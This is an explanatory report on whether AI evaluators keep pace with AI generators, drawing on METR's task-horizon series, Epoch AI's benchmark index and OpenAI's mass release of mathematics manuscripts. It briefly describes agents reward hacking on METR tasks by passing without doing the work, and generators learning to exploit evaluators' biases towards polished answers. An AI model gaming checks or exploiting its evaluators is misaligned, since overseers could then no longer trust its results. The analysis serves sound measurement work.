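# Tracking whether AI evaluation keeps pace with AI generation: lessons from published AI trend series

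## What a record of the lag between AI generation and evaluation would show

AI systems now write programs, mathematical proofs, legal drafts and research reports, and someone has to decide whether the work is good. The *generator* is the AI system that produces a piece of work. The *evaluator* judges it, and can be a person, an AI model, or a person using an AI model. Generators have improved very quickly in the past few years. Evaluators have improved too, in part because they can use the same AI models, but how quickly is much less clear. A *lag series*, which is so far only a proposal, would be a set of repeated, dated, published measurements of how far evaluators are behind generators. Related series already exist, some of which have run for years, and most of what we can sensibly say about a lag series comes from how their makers build, revise and pay for them.

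To test an evaluator, one must know the right verdict, or *ground truth*, from some other source. A calculator can supply it for a long division, but a forecast can't be checked until the event, and specialists may need months to check a two-hundred-page proof. Without ground truth, one can only observe whether two evaluators agree, and they may both make the same mistake.

Most public figures on generators come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A benchmark's answer key serves as its ground truth, but keys contain mistakes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test with questions on subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no system can honestly score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences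 between them are small enough to be noise. MMLU has reached *saturation*, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.

### The gap and the lag

The *generator–evaluator gap* is the difference, on a given date, between the hardest work generators can do and the hardest work evaluators can judge reliably. The *generator–evaluator lag* measures that gap in time, as the number of months since generators were at the level evaluators have reached today.

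Suppose a girl is 140 centimetres tall and her younger brother is 130, a gap of 10 centimetres. If she has been growing 5 centimetres a year, she was his height two years ago, so the lag is two years. If both children then grow 10 centimetres over the next year, the gap is still 10 centimetres, but she was his new height only a year ago, so the lag has halved.

With AI the two can even move in opposite directions. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, expresses a generator's level as a task horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete. In the METR figures that Lee gives, OpenAI's o1 stood at 40 minutes in December 2024, its GPT-5 at 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. Set against these some invented evaluators, who can reliably judge 40-minute work in August 2025 and 3-hour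 work in February 2026:

| Date | Generators (METR) | Evaluators (invented) | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 hours | 40 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 6 months |

A reader would conclude from the gap alone that evaluators were losing ground fast, and from the lag alone that they were catching up, though both figures are correct. The ratio hardly moved, with generators 4.5 times ahead at the first date and 4 times ahead at the second. The lag has the practical advantage of being measured in months, which mean the same thing in every field, while the gaps in programming and medicine may be in units that nobody can convert.

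### Why it matters whether evaluators keep up

Developers train models on evaluators' verdicts. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (a *reward model*) learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the generator towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Information about whether an answer is correct enters this process only through the evaluators' judgments. Suppose a generator writes a clumsy but correct proof and an elegant one with a mistake on page nine. An evaluator who can follow page nine will prefer the correct proof, but one who cannot will probably prefer the elegant one, and training then nudges the generator towards proofs that look right.

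According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An evaluator's approval is a measure of good work, and training makes it the target.

How much harm the lag does depends on the kind of mistakes evaluators make. Random errors mostly make training slower and noisier. Systematic errors, such as favoring confident or polished answers, are more harmful because training can teach a model to exploit them. These biases probably matter more as the work gets harder to judge, since an evaluator who cannot follow the substance has little to go on besides surface features like confidence and polish.

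Companies decide whether to release a model partly by testing what it can do and how it behaves, and people or AI models have to score those tests. Companies could plan around a short, stable lag, but if the lag grew every year, more and more release decisions would rest on scores that deserve little trust.

### The case of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints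 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that checking is falling behind, although one mathematician whom Constantin cites did doubt that anyone had properly checked all the results. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or 0.4%. Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which brings the figure to about 2.4%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. These percentages count only the errors that somebody found. To estimate an error rate, we would also need to know how many papers somebody had read closely enough to find an error. Better checking would increase withdrawals even if the quality of the papers stayed the same.

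The timing is also hard to interpret. The file name of one withdrawn paper includes the date 18 September. If the model finished the paper that day, the error lasted about nineteen days, and only the last of them in public. This could suggest weak checking inside the company or quick correction once the papers were out. Either way, the time it takes to catch one error does not measure the generator–evaluator lag, which concerns how difficult the work can be before evaluators are unable to judge it.

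Many of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician or an AI model rewrites a proof as Lean code, and a computer checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The three withdrawn papers had none. This is consistent with errors surviving where the mechanical check is missing, and OpenAI had itself warned that some results without a formal version could have issues. However, the same error led to all three withdrawals, so they amount to one observation, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code anyway.

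A successful Lean check establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero. No proof of this false statement could pass the check. A subtler error, however, might leave a statement that can be proved but isn't the paper's theorem.

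For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, comes with code for one of its corollaries, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right.

A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but sometimes the comparison is a large job. Axiom Math has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not, as of November 2026, met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The post gives no reason to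 expect that such checks would fail.

The computer has taken over the longest part of the checking, leaving people a shorter and different kind of task. Whether evaluators are closer to generators than they were a year earlier depends on which evaluators are measured. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that recent advances in AI have made it possible for mathematicians to formally verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. This suggests that mathematicians with AI help are now much closer to generators. People working alone seem to have fallen further behind, since AI can now output arguments that the person who prompted it cannot understand, verify or take responsibility for, as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, points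 out in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Both can be true because Lean can certify a proof that no human understands. Averaging the two groups into one number would hide this difference, so separate lines for unaided people, AI models and people with AI help seem better.

The case is not enough to measure a lag. It covers one release at one date, and it includes no measurement of how hard a proof each kind of evaluator could reliably judge and no earlier data for comparison.

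### What a dated series adds to a single score

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU in 2025. That score alone could mean that the model was excellent, that the test was easy, or that progress had stopped. The earlier scores that Lee lists help narrow the possibilities. GPT-3, the best model of 2020, scored 43.9% on the test, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024. Scores nearly doubled in three years, then rose by less than four points in the next two, to just below the highest score that the test's faulty questions allow.

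Scores on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, show that the models were still improving and that the first test had become too easy to measure the improvement. The best score on the harder test rose from 13.4% when it came out in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But the two records can't be joined into one line, because there is no obvious way to convert points on one test into points on the other. A long series needs a unit that remains usable when tests are replaced, and working time, the unit of METR's task horizons, is one candidate.

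Scores for evaluators have the same weakness. Suppose AI models asked to check proofs catch 80% of the errors that testers have planted. Evaluators could be gaining on generators, keeping pace or falling behind. If they also caught 80% last year, they may not have improved, or they may have improved a lot while the proofs became much harder. To know whether evaluators are keeping pace, one needs to measure generators and evaluators on the same scale at the same date, and then measure both again some months later.

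Another difficulty is that a lag series that took its tasks from existing benchmarks would probably understate the lag across work in general. Lee observes that most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much real work is none of these, and people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. Benchmarks therefore measure generators best where evaluators are already strong. Mathematics is among the most favourable fields for evaluators because a proof checker can verify results mechanically.

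It is unclear whether anyone already publishes a lag series, partly because a laboratory or an institute could be running one under another name. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) introduces the latest edition of Stanford University's annual report on AI with the remark that capabilities are advancing quickly and "less so, our ability to measure and manage them." That is a claim about a lag, but it gives no number of months and no date from which to count them. METR's task horizons have dates and a unit, but they describe only generators. Anyone building a lag series could draw on three kinds of precedent: task-horizon series such as METR's, benchmark hubs such as the one run by the research group Epoch AI, and periodic reports such as the AI Index.

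## METR's task-horizon series: how it is measured and revised

METR published its first task horizons in March 2025 and has revised the series several times since. It is probably the existing series closest to what a lag series would need. It puts systems released years apart on one scale, and METR posts its data, code and a dated list of changes, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

### From timed experts to a horizon

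The version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task includes its own ground truth, because it comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's web page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. When too few people finished a task to give a usable timing, or nobody tried it, METR relies on an expert's estimate.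 Such tasks make up 29% of the total, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

The AI model works inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. METR chooses the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then launches six independent runs on each task in the main set, though Alexander Barry gives eight as the usual number in a research note for METR (2026).

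Some agents get a passing score without doing the task properly, which METR calls reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores. A cheat that the reviewers miss counts as a success and lengthens the measured horizon, so this measure of AI generation also depends on how well evaluators detect cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

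METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

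t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the expression in brackets equals 1/4. For an invented agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's observed successes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve each time and measures how much h varies.

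An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, partly because it can do some tasks and not others, and partly because its results on the same task vary. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the unit caught on

Most test scores mean little to people who don't know the test, but nearly everyone has a sense of what an hour's or a day's work is. Nguyen and Fithian regard tying ability to this outside scale as the chart's key idea. They point to an earlier example from education, the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties an abstract ability score to something people can interpret.

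The trend was also easy to state. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first results, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By April 2026, AI researchers and Wall Street investors were poring over the chart, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development.

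The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for eight hours. Short tasks also do not add up to a long horizon, because METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The revision of January 2026

The first set of tasks was too easy for the models that METR expected to test next. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the definition or the time estimate of 53 tasks and left 102 unchanged. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR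 had timed people on only 5 of them.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the first version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Here are five of the new estimates beside the old ones, in minutes, with the confidence interval for each:

| Model | First version | January 2026 | Change | Interval, first version | Interval, January 2026 |
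|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 (1106) in November 2023. In the first version of the series, GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 (1106) (138/8.5), which is 4.0 doublings. In the second version, it was about 59 times as long (214/3.6), or 5.9 doublings, although the models had not changed. They were released about 21 months apart, so a line through these two points alone would give a doubling time of 5.2 months with the old figures and 3.6 months with the new ones.

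For all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Measured from 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but the earliest three models kept their old estimates, so the old and new long-run figures were bound to be similar. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks. The new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because METR had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR accepts that the series now estimates a slightly different quantity.

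METR also switched to different software for running the agents, which could have changed the results by itself. To separate this effect from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old software to 6.0 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On the new tasks, the differences were very small for the three models METR tried, with o3 at 116 and 119 minutes.

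Old figures can remain published after a revision. Months later, the FAQ on METR's results page still listed GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the first version and is well over an hour below the January estimate.

### The March correction and the 16-hour ceiling

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their curves fall to 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the data, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

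The strongest model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added on 20 February. After the correction, its horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes. If the correction took off at most 20%, the earlier figure was no more than about 15 hours. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, whereas the correction moved the estimate by at most a third of a doubling.

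In a note for METR, Barry describes several experiments on the same model. When Barry counted every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record had improved. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled from about 70 minutes.

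A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

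The task lengths are imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this error, METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though Barry is very unsure of the size of the effect. Nearly all the alternatives stay inside the published interval, mostly because the interval is so wide.

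On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." METR added no more points until November, although companies kept releasing models. It had warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work, some of which tests judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take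 a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

In March 2025, METR expected agents to handle a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend continued. On METR's mostly technical tasks, agents reached week-long tasks in 20 months. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

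The new doubling time is 3.6 months, compared with 131 days (about 4.3 months) in the January version. Progress may have sped up, but the change in tasks could also explain the difference, since the January revision alone had shortened the doubling time by more than a month with almost no change in the models. Separating the two explanations would require the same models' horizons on both sets of tasks.

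Extending the line into the future is even riskier. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to the January version. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

### The critics and METR's replies

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that it rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success better than METR's on task families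 left out of the fitting, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The revision cut GPT-4's estimated time horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both estimates lie in the flat stretch, where a small difference in ability can look like a large difference in minutes, so the revision probably changed GPT-4's estimated ability less than the 57% drop suggests.

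In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) had already conceded that a more flexible curve would be better. It had not used one partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought and partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly for longer tasks than it has so far. The November update moved the series into that longer range.

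METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the timings as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

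It makes sense that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every task length and every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. It would change if the proportional error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but could not test this without more data from METR.

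In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, Naam finds that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the METR-style estimate is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure works out at about 12 minutes.

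The long horizons in this comparison were extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. The 26.7-hour figure is well past the point at which METR had called its own measurements unreliable.

METR had also said for some time that its horizons do not carry over to ordinary jobs. Its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and its contractors, whom it compares to new hires, lack the background that employees have. A task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and a 33-fold difference is within that range.

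These replies address the level of the horizons better than their growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but those also came from benchmarks rather than real work. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the trend is slower on real work, but if it is, timing METR's current tasks more accurately would not reveal it.

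### What carries over to a lag series

The lag should be less sensitive than the horizons to many of these problems. Suppose that evaluators in August 2025 could reliably judge work only up to the level of the November 2023 GPT-4, while the best generator was GPT-5. The January revision would have widened the gap from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. The lag would have stayed at 21 months, as long as the evaluators still matched GPT-4 on the new tasks, because the release dates did not change. For the same reason, the uneven steps that Nguyen and Fithian found would distort the gap much more than the lag.

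This works only if one reads the lag from the dated record. Someone who instead multiplies the gap in doublings by a doubling time could easily take the two numbers from different versions. In the invented case, multiplying the new gap of 5.9 doublings by the old doubling time of 165 days gives a lag of about 32 months, which is 11 months too long. Anyone publishing a lag would need to state which version of the data it comes from.

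Generators and evaluators would also need to share one set of task lengths, because an error common to both cancels out, as it does in METR's doubling time. If separate teams timed the tasks for generators and the tasks for evaluators, a 2.3-fold error in only one set would shift the comparison by about 1.2 doublings, or four to five months at METR's recent doubling times.

METR's 16-hour ceiling would matter less while evaluators lag well behind generators. If evaluators are a year behind, they match year-old generators, for which METR had more tasks of the right length and narrower confidence intervals. The ceiling becomes a problem when evaluators get close to the frontier, or when they can judge longer work than the available test items cover.

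METR could not include all its old models in the January version, partly because some were no longer available, and this weakens the older part of the record. A lag series could guard against this problem by saving the generators' work as well as their scores, so that later evaluators can judge a proof or program even when the model that wrote it is no longer available. Saving work does not solve the problem for AI evaluators, because a retired model cannot grade new items.

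Human working time may also be a poor unit outside software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and finds the horizons useful for ranking models, but specific to the chosen problems and human timings. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. How long work takes to produce may be an even weaker guide to how hard it is to judge, since a calculator can check an hour of long division but not an hour of legal argument.

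## Benchmark hubs that join many tests into one scale

METR pays people to time its tasks, so extending its series to harder work is slow and expensive. A benchmark hub mostly reuses existing tests. Its staff run some, import other people's results for the rest, and publish everything in one place. Epoch AI, which runs the Benchmarking Hub, also combines the results into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

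### How the hub gets its scores

For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI uses the same prompts for every model and keeps each model's default temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It runs most of these tests more than once, including 16 times for most models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For many runs, anyone can read the model's answers in the log and check the scoring. The data is free to download and reuse.

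Some tests would cost too much to run, so Epoch copies the results from official leaderboards or original reports and records where each score came from. Imported scores can differ a lot from Epoch's own. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but it averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, across Epoch's 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't easily tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts or temperatures.

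Fixed settings also have problems. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not write their answers in the form that the scoring program required. Their low scores therefore reflected a limitation of the evaluator.

### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, with funding from Google DeepMind. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as:

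score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises as models improve.

The approach comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the agent's horizon as C and the logarithm of the task's length as D, although its steepness is set for each agent instead of each test. More importantly, METR gets D from how long people take, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch's method lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder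 to interpret.

Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Suppose model X has taken only Test 1, model Y only Test 2, and model Z both. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and Test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Z | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Y | not taken | 50% | 3 |

Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%, X has a capability of 1 and Z has a capability of 2. Z's 27% on Test 2 is σ(−1), so Test 2 must be one unit above Z, at 3. Y scored 50% on that test, so Y is also at 3, two units above X. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on Test 1 and X would score 12% on Test 2.

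The example depends on knowing the slopes. If Test 2 had a slope of 2, the same scores would put both the test and Y at 2.5. Z's results alone aren't enough to determine the slope, but adding results from a second model that had taken both tests could be. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

### Fixing the scale and fitting the numbers

Scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The zero point and the size of the unit therefore have to be chosen, as they do for temperature. Celsius set them using the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

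Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty of their own, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The fit in the founding paper started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds.

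Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each number and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced the change on 4 November 2026. One reason for it, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* profile page, is better-justified uncertainty estimates.

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, up from 41 benchmarks in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to the list in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and for 14 from developers' own reports.

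### What the index has measured

The founding paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with METR's. They took the models that both had measured, fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the task horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The R², which would be 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.85. Single benchmarks with enough data had a median of 0.62. The fitted relationship was:

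horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives about 181 minutes, while METR's estimate at the time was 138.

The paper's text gives a horizon doubling time of around 5 months for growth of 0.55 units a year, but a footnote gives about 4. The footnote's figure matches the formula, in which the horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.188 units. At 0.55 units a year, that takes 0.34 years, or 4.1 months. The doubling time is 5.0 months only at the slow end of the interval, and at the fast end it is 3.4 months.

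METR's horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks, so the match was a real test of the method. They are among the 59 benchmarks now used, so future agreement between the two series will be weaker evidence.

Progress on the index has since been faster than its long-run average. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for the leading non-reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

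Detecting a change of pace is also harder than measuring the pace. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Using a lag series to test whether the lag had started to grow would raise a similar problem.

*Messier* (2026) provides some outside support for the index's ranking. It used results from other collections of agent tests and a simpler statistical model in which every task has the same slope. For the 74 AI models in common, the rank correlation with Epoch's index was 0.84.

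### Where the joining breaks down

The formula assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being excellent in its own field.

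New, hard tests are difficult to place on the scale because most models score near zero on them. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 2% puts the test 3.9 units above the model, while a score of 1% puts it 4.6 units above. That one percentage point moves the test by 0.7 units, more than a year of progress on the founding paper's scale. Near 50%, one percentage point moves it by 0.04 units. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Epoch now admits a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

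Answer keys can also contain far more errors on hard tests. Errors affected 43% of the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with about 6.5% of MMLU. Epoch rescales such scores so that the highest honest score counts as 100%, which would turn a raw 28.5% on that version of FrontierMath into 50%. If a test's writers cannot reliably determine the right answers, the answer key has the same weakness that a lag series is meant to measure.

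Unequal test conditions affect the index. Epoch takes each model's highest score across settings, which favors models tested in more settings. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch's own runs and the independent leaderboards limit this bias because they report unflattering results too.

Ho and colleagues' method gives a benchmark roughly twice the influence if someone splits it into two equally difficult halves, even though the questions stay the same.

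Finally, old values change when Epoch adds data, because it estimates everything together. Here are four models' values in an earlier snapshot that Epoch AI published, when the index covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and in the September 2026 data:

| Model | Earlier snapshot | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 138.0 | 139.7 | +1.7 |
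| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |

Part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise probably comes from a change in method. The earlier snapshot had separate values for the model with and without extended thinking, and 142.5 was the higher of the two. The later figure combines its best scores from all settings. Kimi K2 had only one entry in the earlier snapshot, so its rise more likely comes from new data. At 14 points a year, 5.7 points is about five months of progress.

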